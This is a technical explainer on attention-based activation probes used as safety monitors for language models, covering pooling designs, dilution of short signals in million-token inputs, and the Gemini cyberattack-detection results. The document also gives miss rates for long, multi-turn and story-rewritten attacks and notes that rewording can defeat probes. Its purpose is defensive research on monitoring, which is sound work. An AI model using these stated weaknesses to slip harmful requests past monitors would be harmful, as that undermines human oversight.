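The image study also gives the most detailed evidence on which extra parameters are worth having. Its probes classify images from ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The frozen model in the table below divides each image into patches, which serve as tokens, and produces a 768-entry activation for each patch. Most of the probes' parameters are in the final classifier, which has 769,000 because there are so many categories.

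| Pooling | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 million | 66.7% |
| One query | 0.77 million | 71.7% |
| One query, two-layer scoring network | 1.36 million | 72.3% |
| One query, three-layer scoring network | 1.95 million | 72.8% |
| 12 queries, with key and value matrices | 1.95 million | 75.1% |
| 12 queries, with a value matrix only | 1.36 million | 75.1% |
| 32 queries, with a value matrix only | 1.38 million | 75.6% |

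A single query vector adds only 768 parameters and raises accuracy by five percentage points. Making the scoring function non-linear adds almost 600,000 more parameters but raises accuracy by only about half a point. Twelve queries with a value matrix score nearly three points higher than one query with a two-layer scoring network, although both probes have 1.36 million parameters. On this task, using several queries was much more useful than using a more complex scoring function.

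Removing the key matrix, which also has about 590,000 parameters, leaves accuracy at 75.1%, as expected when the queries are full-length. Accuracy soon levels off as more queries are added, with 74.8% for eight queries, 75.6% for 32, and 75.5% for 128.

The value matrix matters more. Without it, the 12-query probe drops to 72.1%, barely better than one query, because each query pools only a different twelfth of the activation's entries. Most language-model probes avoid this problem by giving every head a full-length value vector, which is practical when there is only one label instead of 1,000.

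Adding the value matrix to the mean probe also raised its accuracy, from 66.7% to 68.0%, even though the matrix doesn't let the probe compute anything new. Averaging and classification are both linear, so the final classifier could absorb the matrix. The extra 1.3 points must therefore come from how training went. This is more than the gain from increasing the number of queries from eight to 128, so small differences in accuracy between probe designs may have little to do with capacity.

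How much a probe gains from attention also depends on the frozen model. Linear probes usually used a single summary activation that the model computes for the whole image. Attention improved on this by 7.9 points for the model in the table, which was trained to fill in missing patches, but by only 0.4 to 0.5 points for DINOv3, whose summary activation was already very good. The difference resembles the one between language tasks where the last token's activation contains the evidence and tasks where it does not.

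When the study used only 5% of ImageNet for training, the attention probe closed 75% of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning the whole model, compared with 50% on the full dataset. The amount of data may explain why McKenzie and colleagues instead found an advantage for the mean on small sets. They had fewer texts than entries in the activation, whereas 5% of ImageNet is still about 64,000 pictures, or more than 80 per entry. Fine-tuning may also lose more accuracy than probing when data is scarce, which would narrow the gap.

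### When the weights settle on one token

An attention probe can train poorly even with plenty of labelled data. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on generated children's stories, then probed them for each story's topic, theme, style and narrative features. They tried three ways of pooling the tokens before a linear classifier. One of these, which they call softmax pooling, works the same way as an attention probe, with a learned query separate from the classifier.

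It often fixated on a single token. Mean pooling also did badly, and Finke and colleagues suspect that it could not filter out uninformative tokens. The best rule by far, according to their appendix, used the query scores as weights without a softmax:

score = (s_1·u_1 + … + s_n·u_n)/n

They give no accuracy figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Without the softmax, weights can be negative and need not sum to one. One token can gain weight without taking any from the others, which suits a story whose theme shows up in many places. Yet the two rules are closely related when q is short. The attention weights are then approximately (1 + s_j − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average query score. Putting these weights into the attention formula gives approximately

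mean value score + covariance of the query and value scores

The unnormalised rule gives the same covariance plus the product of the two averages. The rules differ greatly only once the softmax has concentrated the weights, so this concentration, rather than the use of learned weights, probably caused the trouble in SimpleStories.

The optimisation is a much more likely cause than a shortage of labels, because Finke and colleagues used about 262,000 stories and their largest models have activations of only 512 entries. They used a learning rate of 0.05 with the Muon optimiser, and large steps can push nearly all the weight onto one token early in training. The gradient for q then almost vanishes, so the probe may never recover. A shorter query or smaller steps might have changed the ranking.

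Another remedy is to limit the query scores. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, apply a tanh to each query score in a probe they call a scoring attention gate. This keeps each score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a text of 100 tokens, a single token can receive at most about 7% of the total weight.

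Meyoyan and Del Corro combine activations from all layers of the model. They pool the tokens within each layer, then pool the resulting layer vectors in the same way. With Llama-3.2-3B, they compared three versions:

- fixed pooling, which uses a mean or a maximum and needs about 3,000 parameters;
- the gate, which has one query vector per layer and another for combining the layers, about 100,000 parameters in total;
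- full self-attention, in which tokens are compared with one another before pooling, with about 35 million parameters.

The first three rows of the table give F1 scores for detecting toxic or harmful prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of positives the probe catches. The other rows give accuracy at recognising sentiment or emotion. All figures are percentages.

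| Training data | Test data | Fixed pooling | Gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| SST-2 short reviews | SST-2 short reviews | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Emotion | Emotion | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

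More capacity helped in every row. ToxicChat has only 10,166 prompts, including the test set, so the self-attention probe had more than 3,400 parameters for every prompt it trained on, yet it still did best. Size alone is therefore not a reason to rule out a large probe, at least when researchers have several thousand labels and tune the probe on validation data. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset. Their smallest dataset had 7,000 examples, and they say the minimum needed is unclear.

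The third row is especially relevant to overfitting because the probes were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat. The gate's lead over fixed pooling grew from 3 points to 11 on ToxicChat. It should have shrunk if the larger probes had mainly learned the peculiarities of WildGuardMix. F1 depends on the choice of threshold, but the ranking was the same on a measure that needs no threshold.

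This differs from the deception and high-stakes results in Llama-3.1-8B, where the mean probe did slightly better than the attention probe on the least familiar formats. One likely reason is that the deception and high-stakes training texts were much more uniform than WildGuardMix, which contains about 89,000 examples from several sources and covers many kinds of harm and attack. A pattern that holds across such varied data is more likely to hold elsewhere.

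The comparison may also overstate the value of weighting tokens, because the gate learns to weight layers as well and the published scores do not separate the two effects. Fixed pooling treats all layers the same, while an ordinary mean probe uses one well-chosen layer. The gain also depends on the language model. On ToxicChat, the gate beat fixed pooling by 7.0 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 7.7 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by only 1.9 with GPT-OSS-20B.

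### Learning the task instead of reading the model

A probe can also do well on new texts and still mislead researchers about the language model. If a probe detects deception accurately, the model may represent the fact that it is deceiving someone, or the probe may have learned to recognise deception from information about the words. The second explanation is more plausible when the probe has more capacity.

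In the image study, a linear probe at layer 6 of 12 classified 45.8% of the pictures correctly, and an attention probe classified 69.6% correctly. These accuracies alone don't show why the attention probe did better. The categories may already be present at that layer but spread over the patches, so that only a good pooling rule can collect them, or the probe may be doing work that the later layers would otherwise do.

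Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks could be about as accurate as linear probes on the real task but much less selective.

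Their method labels single words, so a probe for whole texts needs a different control. For example, a researcher could choose 100 common words, assign each one to "positive" or "negative" at random, keep only texts that contain exactly one of them, and give each text the label of its word. An attention probe should do better than a mean probe here, because its query can learn to give the chosen words more weight. If its advantage on the real task is no larger than on this control, the advantage may come only from picking out words.

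Another control is to train the same probe on activations from an untrained network, made by replacing the language model's learned parameters with random ones. Chrupała and colleagues did this with three speech models. Their phoneme classifiers showed a clear difference between the trained and random models with both mean and attention pooling. For one of the models, a classifier given one moment of a recording at a time showed only a minor difference. Because random networks still pass on a good deal of information that a probe can use, Chrupała and colleagues recommend always reporting results for untrained networks.

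Finke and colleagues found the same effect in text. When they randomised all the parameters of their 35-million-parameter model, probes still reached about 40% of the accuracy they had with the trained model. When they disabled only what the attention layers had learned, probes kept 50% to 80% of their original accuracy. A random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can still recognise words that suggest a topic, such as "pirate" or "dinosaur". The 60% of accuracy lost with the fully random model is better evidence that training the language model created something useful to the probe.

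For language-model monitors, a simple text classifier provides a similar baseline and takes very little compute. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, a classifier that saw only which words occurred reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so much of the synthetic task could be solved from vocabulary. On the outside datasets, however, the attention probe did much better than a word-frequency classifier. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than a list of telling words, although it doesn't show exactly what the probe learned.

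Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, test whether a monitor uses traces of how the model arrived at its answer or needs only what the model can work out by rereading the finished conversation. In one task, the model judges whether someone in an anecdote behaved wrongly, and the user hints at an answer. The monitor has to predict whether the hint changed the model's answer.

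Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original run and others on altered versions of it. One version paraphrased the prompt, another put the whole conversation, word for word, into a single user message, and a third added a system prompt before it. The labels always came from the original run. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor trained on the original run had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for the single-message and system-prompt versions and 0.88 for the paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks, its advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014.

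So most of the monitors' performance did not depend on traces of the original computation, though they could use such traces when necessary. In a separate test, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to distinguish the two cases even though the text did not indicate which was which. The original computation also helped more when paraphrasing the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour.

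These monitors are much more powerful than attention probes because they add small trained matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the language model's own layers and can use those layers to analyse the conversation. An attention probe can use only what one pass of the model has already computed, so it has less scope to solve the task itself. The result still shows why a high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor has found a hidden trace of the model's decision.

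For a practical monitor, this distinction matters less than accuracy in deployment. A probe that detects harmful requests by their wording may still be useful. But a text classifier that needs little compute might do the same job, and the probe could fail when an attacker changes the wording.

### Testing whether the extra capacity is worth it

A sensible test starts with a mean probe on a well-chosen layer. Its training problem is convex, so the researcher can check whether training has finished, for instance by seeing whether AdamW and L-BFGS reach nearly the same loss with the same penalty on large parameters. The researcher then adds one kind of capacity at a time, first a query vector, then more heads, then a non-linear layer. The mean probe should get the non-linear layer too.

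Every probe should get the same amount of tuning, including the number of settings tried, and enough steps to finish training. Giving every probe the same number of steps does not guarantee that they all finish. In the image study, the attention probe with 32 queries reached only 60.0% after ten passes through ImageNet but 75.6% after 90. Stopping it at ten would have ranked it below the linear probe, which reached 67.7% after 90 passes.

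Heavy tuning can mislead when there is little validation data. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings on 100 validation texts, and every setting has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 97% by luck. Real settings make similar mistakes on the same texts, so the effect is usually smaller, but the final comparison still needs texts that weren't used to choose the settings.

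Each probe should also be trained with several seeds. The median and spread of the results are more informative than the best run, since a more variable probe will have a better best run even if it is no better on average. When the training set is small, researchers should also vary which texts it contains, because the choice of 50 texts may affect the result more than the random starting point.

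The test set should include texts from sources that weren't used in training. McKenzie and colleagues trained their attention probe on one part of the synthetic data and tested it on another, for example on texts in a different language or on longer messages than those in training. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote all of those texts, and the same kind of probe did poorly on the outside Mental Health dataset. Testing on a random split of one dataset, or even a split by topic, can therefore miss weaknesses that appear on texts from a new source.

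Finally, a learning curve shows whether more labels would help. The researcher trains each probe on, say, 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 texts and tests it each time on the same outside sources. If the mean probe has levelled off while the attention probe is still improving, more labels could be worthwhile. If both have levelled off and the mean probe is ahead, more texts of the same kind probably won't change the ranking, so it would be better to collect texts from new sources or keep the simpler mean probe.

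## Why does it miss short signals in long inputs, and what helps?

An attention probe can miss a short signal when deployment texts are much longer than the training texts. The attention weights add up to one, so every added token takes some weight from the tokens already there. A short signal can lose almost all its weight this way, which researchers call dilution.

### How the weight shrinks

Suppose that one token in a text of n tokens has a query score g higher than the others, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is

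a = e^g/(e^g + n − 1)

Let g be 5, so that this token has about 148 times the weight of any other single token. If its value score is 10, every other value score is −2, and b = 0, the score for the whole text is 12a − 2.

| Tokens in the text | Weight of the token | Score | After the sigmoid | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | −0.4 | 0.39 | 6.9 |
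| 10,000 | 0.015 | −1.8 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 13.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe stops flagging the text when it reaches 744 tokens. A mean probe with the same value scores would already miss it at six tokens.

The last column comes from setting e^g equal to n − 1, so that the token weighs as much as all the others together. This gives g = ln(n − 1), which rises by about 2.3 each time the text gets ten times longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for a group of important tokens. A longer signal helps only a little. Together, twenty tokens with a gap of 5 get 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of a million.

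*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores entering a softmax over n tokens stay within fixed bounds, every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. An attention probe's query q is fixed after training, so this applies to the probe as long as the activations don't keep growing with the length of the text. If the highest and lowest query scores differ by δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n. With δ = 20, that limit is above 1 even for a million tokens, so the proof doesn't show that every attention probe must fail at lengths people actually use.

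### Why training on short texts doesn't prevent it

Once the gap is large enough for short training texts, increasing it further barely lowers the loss. In the 100-token example, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.0055 on a positive text. Raising the gap to 14 would lower the loss by less than 0.006, so two probes with these gaps would look equally good on short validation texts. In a text of a million tokens, the probe with a gap of 14 would still score 4.6, while the probe with a gap of 5 would score −2.

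One possible fix is to scale up q as the text gets longer. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers a similar rule for the attention layers of language models, which multiplies the scores by s·ln n, where s is a tuned constant. If s is chosen to leave a 100-token text unchanged, the rule triples q for a text of a million tokens. The score gap of 5 becomes 15, and the important token gets 77% of the weight.

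That calculation assumes all the other query scores are equal. Suppose instead that they follow a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of 1. Tripling q triples this spread too, and the exponential magnifies the high scores far more than it shrinks the low ones. Relative to the important token, the other tokens then have about 90 times the total weight they would have with equal scores. The important token's share of the weight drops from 77% to about 3.5%.

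*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With α = 1.5, if one token scores at least 2 higher than the others and the others all score the same, it gets all the weight at any input length. Both papers study attention inside language models, so neither shows how well its remedy would work in a probe.

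Dilution inside the language model could also weaken the signal before it reaches the probe. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this in six guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, by tracking how much attention an unsafe passage received from the token where the model makes its decision. As the surrounding text grew, it took attention away from the passage, while the chat template did not. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the longer input, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so the loss came from the amount of unrelated text rather than from input length itself.

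### Million-token prompts in the Gemini study

In a January 2026 study of probes at this scale, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training texts included 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

The long harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by having Gemini recall GitHub repositories related to ordinary coding requests, then adding the code before or after each request. They made the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They then removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data. The published miss rates are consistent with a test set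 of 231 long attacks, except for the probe trained on long texts, which was evaluated separately.

The main measure is a weighted average of nine error rates. False alarms have a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic and 2 on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The paper's formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published errors match a weight of 2. At a weight of 2, missing 10% more of the long attacks adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the weighted error, so a probe can have a low weighted error while missing most long attacks.

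Both columns of false alarms in the table start from the same kind of coding request, so comparing them shows the effect of adding a large amount of code. "In use" refers to a pooling rule that replaces the one used in training.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Mean in training, moving average in use | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
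| Attention | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, with long training texts | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention in training, maxima in use | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Windows in training, maxima in use | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
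| Automated search, early design | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Automated search, final design | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The plain attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts. It therefore triggered too rarely, as dilution predicts, although the paper's text says that softmax weighting suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts". When ordinary code gets nearly all the weight, harmful and harmless prompts both score close to the average for ordinary code, which is below the threshold.

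The results also suggest that the harmful request is still recognisable in the activations. The probes that take maxima or use windows were given the same kind of activations and trained only on short texts, yet most of them missed less than 5% of the long attacks. Windowed attention is better evidence for this than a probe that flags 44% of harmless prompts, because it flags only 1.2% of them.

Long inputs are also difficult for some language models used as classifiers. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models to judge the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

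### Training on long texts

Adding long texts to the training data lowered the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3%, so the architecture can handle a million tokens when trained on long inputs. This fits the derivation, since the score gap a token needs to get half the attention weight is only about three times as large at a million tokens as at 100.

However, training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. For a model with activations of 8,192 entries, a single layer produces about 8.2 billion numbers for a million-token text, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The full set of activations did not fit into the memory of the accelerator chips, even on a large cluster. Kramár and colleagues had to move data in and out of that memory during training, use smaller batches and write their own loading software.

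The long texts fixed the length problem, but the probe still missed 29% of the multi-turn attacks and 36% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

### Taking the maximum

MultiMax avoids dilution by removing the softmax. Each head has a value vector v_h but no query vector, and the probe adds up each head's highest value score:

score = max_j(v_1·y_j) + … + max_j(v_H·y_j) + b

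Here y_j is the output of the small network that transforms each token's activation. In the one-token example, a one-head MultiMax probe would score 10 at every input length.

Harmless text added at the end cannot lower this score, so an attacker cannot hide a request that way. But a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. If the value scores of harmless tokens were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest would average 2.5 among 100 tokens, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. As texts got longer, a threshold chosen on short ones would eventually be too low.

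False alarms follow this pattern. For MultiMax, they rise from 0.3% of short harmless prompts to 7.8% of long ones, and with 20 heads, from 1.1% to 82.1%. Each head adds upward drift, so the total drift grows in proportion to the number of heads. If the heads vary independently, the random variation in their sum grows only with the square root of that number. More heads would then make the drift larger relative to ordinary differences between prompts, although the study does not test this explanation.

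The moving-average probe has a similar problem, because it also keeps the highest value it reaches. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

Replacing the softmax with maxima after training also lets a token with very little attention weight determine the result. A high value score on such a token has little effect on the loss during training, so the optimiser does little to lower it. This probably contributes to the 44% false alarm rate of the probe trained with attention and scored with maxima. A similar change of rule lowered the AUROC of the last-token probes in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* by up to 0.10.

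A higher threshold can remove many of these false alarms. Kramár and colleagues report results for an earlier version of their measure, which gave misses a fifth of the weight and therefore favoured higher thresholds. Under that measure, the probe trained with attention and scored with maxima flagged 3.8% of long harmless prompts instead of 44%, and missed only 2.2% of long attacks. The choice of seed may also have changed, so the threshold might not explain the whole difference. On short texts, however, the probe missed 24% of attacks instead of 8%. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for long prompts, which would require long texts for calibration but not for training.

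### Attention within short windows

A probe can also keep the softmax but limit how many tokens compete for weight. For every window of ten consecutive tokens, the probe of Kramár and colleagues computes

(sum of e^(s_j)·u_j over the window)/(sum of e^(s_j) over the window)

and keeps the highest result. In the example, the important token competes with only nine others, so a gap of 5 gives it 94% of the weight. The score is 9.3, whether the text has 100 tokens or a million.

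This design missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Like MultiMax, it takes a maximum, in this case over nearly a million windows, but it is less prone to false alarms. A single token with a high value score is not enough to cause one, because neighbouring tokens can reduce its weight, as "laughing" does to "collapsed" in the four-token sentence. Training also uses the same windows, so it penalises a high score in any window of a harmless text, not just a high average.

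That may explain why a later switch to maxima harms a windowed probe much less than a plain attention probe. After the switch, the windowed probe flagged 1.9% of the long harmless prompts, while the plain probe flagged 44%. Adding heads within windows also did little harm. A windowed probe with 20 heads missed 5.2% of long attacks and flagged 1.0% of long harmless prompts.

Windows raise the false alarm rate on short harmless prompts, and most ordinary traffic is likely to be short. The windowed probe flagged 0.7% of these prompts and the plain attention probe 0.3%, or about 4,000 more false alarms per million. Windows could also work poorly when the evidence consists of two passages far apart, because no window contains both. This weakness did not show up on multi-turn attacks, of which the windowed probe missed 26% and the plain attention probe 36%. The reason may be that the activation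 at the later passage can reflect the earlier one.

### Designs found by automated search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Training each one on long texts would have taken a great deal of compute, which was one reason they kept the training texts short.

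The search arrived at maxima without having been given MultiMax as an example. One early design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head in place of a plain sum. The final design is more complicated:

1. It normalises each token's activation and passes it through a small network.
2. It computes several features for each token and multiplies each by a gate, a positive number that depends on the same token.
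3. It takes the highest and the lowest value of each gated feature over the whole text.
4. It combines these values in a linear classifier.

Like attention weights, the gates can make a token count more or less. But they don't have to add up to one, so adding a million tokens doesn't reduce the weight of an important one. Keeping the lowest value as well as the highest lets a token with strong evidence against what the probe detects lower the score, which MultiMax does not allow.

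The final design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and had the lowest false alarm rate of any probe on short harmless prompts, at 0.1%. It was weaker on known jailbreaks, missing 11% of them, compared with 2% for the windowed probe and 42% for the early design.

Long texts were also a slightly easier test for it than for the other probes. The vectors and networks were trained only on short texts, but the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because the same design also did well on other datasets with a different model.

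### How certain the ranking is

Kramár and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on lucky seeds by resampling the results of each design's 100 training runs. In each resample, they picked the run with the best validation error for each design and compared the designs' test errors. Windowed attention beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of these comparisons and beat MultiMax in more than 99.9%. The final design from the automated search beat plain attention in more than 96%.

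None of the best designs was a clear winner. Windowed attention beat the final searched design in 51% of comparisons and the variant of windowed attention that uses maxima in 48%. The researchers chose windowed attention for further experiments partly because the variant's results had much wider error bars.

Resampling the seeds does not account for the limited number of test prompts. If there were 231 long attacks, a miss rate of 3.0% means seven misses, with a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. Sampling error of this size could explain the gaps among the repaired probes, but the gap between windowed attention and plain attention is far too large for that.

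The overall ranking also depends on how much weight a missed attack gets. Under the earlier measure, windowed attention and plain attention had similar weighted errors (0.88% and 0.94%), although windowed attention missed 10% of the long attacks and plain attention missed 92%. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because they considered such high miss rates unacceptable. Someone choosing a probe for long inputs should therefore look at the separate error rates.

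All these figures come from one subject, cyberattacks, and one language model. The long prompts are artificial, made by attaching a short request to a large amount of public code. A long conversation or a report with several suspicious passages would give the probe more than one chance to detect the problem. On public datasets of ordinary length, windowed attention had no advantage over plain attention.

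### Later tests on other models

Studies published later in 2026 tested parts of this result on open models, though with much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compared pooling rules for detecting made-up content in three models' answers to factual questions. It limited answers to 256 or 1,024 tokens, and those under the higher limit averaged between 391 and 983 tokens. Taking the maximum of each learned feature gave the highest average AUROC for all three models at both limits. This supports using maxima to find local evidence. However, the test did not apply a threshold from short texts to much longer ones, so it provides little evidence about false alarms that increase with length.

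A study by He and colleagues compared mean, softmax, attention and windowed attention probes with their own method, which averages the eight highest window scores. This avoids dilution because each of the eight windows has a weight of one eighth, however long the input is. The chemical and biological exchanges in the study averaged about 3,000 tokens, roughly 1/300 the length of the long Gemini prompts.

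On the biology tests, the method from He and colleagues did better than all the other probes, including windowed attention, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to the method relying less on a few high-scoring tokens. On the chemistry tests, it beat Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss by 1.6 to 7.9 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, its gain was at most 1.1 points, and the best of the other probes sometimes did better. The shorter texts may be one reason, but they point out that the labels in that dataset also follow looser definitions.

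In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) applied MultiMax to Qwen3.5-9B. They hid passages with personal data in half of a set of documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, and trained on 1,000 of the documents. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a small neural network applied to the average activation reached 72%. Some of that gap may come from the choice of layer, because MultiMax used a middle layer and the other probe used the last one. With only 100 test documents, MultiMax's true accuracy could still be about 97%.

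In a larger test, the probes had to detect user prompts that contradicted the system prompt. Across four models, MultiMax was 12 to 14 points more accurate than a small network applied to the last token. Again, the two probes used different layers.

The hidden-data experiment did not include an attention probe, but Zhang and colleagues tested something similar. They added a learned vector after the end of the document and passed it through an extra layer that the model normally uses to predict several tokens ahead. That layer applies softmax attention to the whole document, and a linear classifier uses its output. This method also classified all 100 documents correctly, so softmax attention could still find a short passage at 2,048 tokens, with training and test documents of the same length.

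## What does it cost to run?

An attention probe adds very little computation to a language model that is already processing the text. For each token, a head computes two dot products, each with d multiplications and about d additions. That comes to about 4d operations per head per token, or 32,768 for d = 8,192. The softmax adds a few more.

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. All figures in the table use the same counting method. The probe figures are calculated for d = 8,192, and the model figures are estimates by McKenzie and colleagues.

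| Classifier | Operations per token | Relative to a one-head attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 16,384 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, one head | 32,768 | 1 |
| Attention probe, eight heads | 262,144 | 8 |
| Network of width 100, then ten heads | 1.7 million | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 490,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 4.3 million |

The model figures leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows per token as the text gets longer. For Llama-3.3-70B, these comparisons add less than 4% to the work per token at 4,000 tokens but would nearly double it at 100,000. The probe's work per token is the same at any length.

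### What the published savings count

McKenzie and colleagues report that their probe uses six orders of magnitude less compute than separate monitors of about 8 to 12 billion parameters, which detect high-stakes conversations about equally well. However, they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for the language models and as one for the probe. If both are counted the same way, an 8-billion-parameter monitor still uses about 490,000 times as much compute as the probe.

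Kramár and colleagues claim that their probe costs over 10,000 times less than a Gemini classifier. They base the classifier's cost on the price of calling Gemini through Google's paid API and don't explain how they price the probe, so their figure is not directly comparable with a count of operations. Their probe also contains a small network, which accounts for nearly all of its arithmetic.

Both claims exclude the computation needed to produce the activations. Running Llama-3.3-70B up to layer 31 only to feed a probe would take about 54 billion operations per token, as many as a full pass of Gemma-3-27B. In the high-stakes study, prompting Gemma-3-27B gave better results than the probe.

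### Delays in practice

Operation counts also leave out the time it takes to fetch the activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured this for a linear probe that reads the last prompt token at every layer. The probe added 0.69 milliseconds on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.38 milliseconds on Qwen3-1.7B, although its input from the larger model had 11 times as many numbers. Most of the delay is therefore probably fixed overhead rather than arithmetic.

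Copying activations inefficiently can take far more time than running the probe itself. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) tested software that copies the activations of all layers to the host computer's memory. One tool paused the model during every copy, and each generated token took five to eight times as long. Copying in the background added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. A typical attention probe needs activations from only one layer and can run on the same chip as the model, so it can avoid most of this copying.

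Two monitors show that reading a model's activations during generation can add little overhead. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives an overhead below 0.5% for a probe built into two widely used serving programs. *AERIC* (2026) reports a 2.34% increase in average latency on Qwen3-8B, measured on 63 harmful prompts. Neither is a plain attention probe, but both use activations the model has already computed.

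### Updating the score one token at a time

The softmax runs over all the tokens, so it might seem that every new token requires the probe to start again. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. The probe needs only two running totals per head, the sum of the exponentials and the same sum weighted by the value scores:

Z_n = e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)

T_n = e^(s_1)·u_1 + … + e^(s_n)·u_n

The weighted average after n tokens is f_n = T_n/Z_n. When token n + 1 arrives, the probe computes its two scores, adds e^(s_(n+1)) to Z and e^(s_(n+1))·u_(n+1) to T, and discards the activation. Substituting T_n = Z_n·f_n gives an equivalent form:

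f_(n+1) = f_n + β·(u_(n+1) − f_n), where β = e^(s_(n+1))/Z_(n+1)

β is the new token's attention weight at the moment it arrives. The score moves towards the new value score by that fraction of the distance, as in a moving average whose α changes with every token. The total work grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory needed does not grow at all.

Large query scores can overflow, because e^89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. A position bias makes this more likely, since with m = 0.01 it adds 100 to the query score by token 10,000.

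*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) prevents overflow in Z by also keeping the highest score so far, M. The probe can do the same for T by storing both totals divided by e^M. If a new token raises the maximum from M to M′, the probe first multiplies both totals by e^(M − M′). It then adds e^(s − M′) to Z and e^(s − M′)·u to T, where s and u are the new token's scores. No exponent is above zero, so the exponentials cannot overflow.

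The table covers the first three words of "Grandpa collapsed laughing again". The value scores are the same as before, but every query score is 100 higher. This leaves the weights unchanged but would make the plain sums overflow.

| New token | s | u | M | Z/e^M | T/e^M | Score f | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandpa | 100 | −1 | 100 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| collapsed | 100 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
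| laughing | 102 | −1 | 102 | 1.271 | −0.594 | −0.47 | 0.39 |

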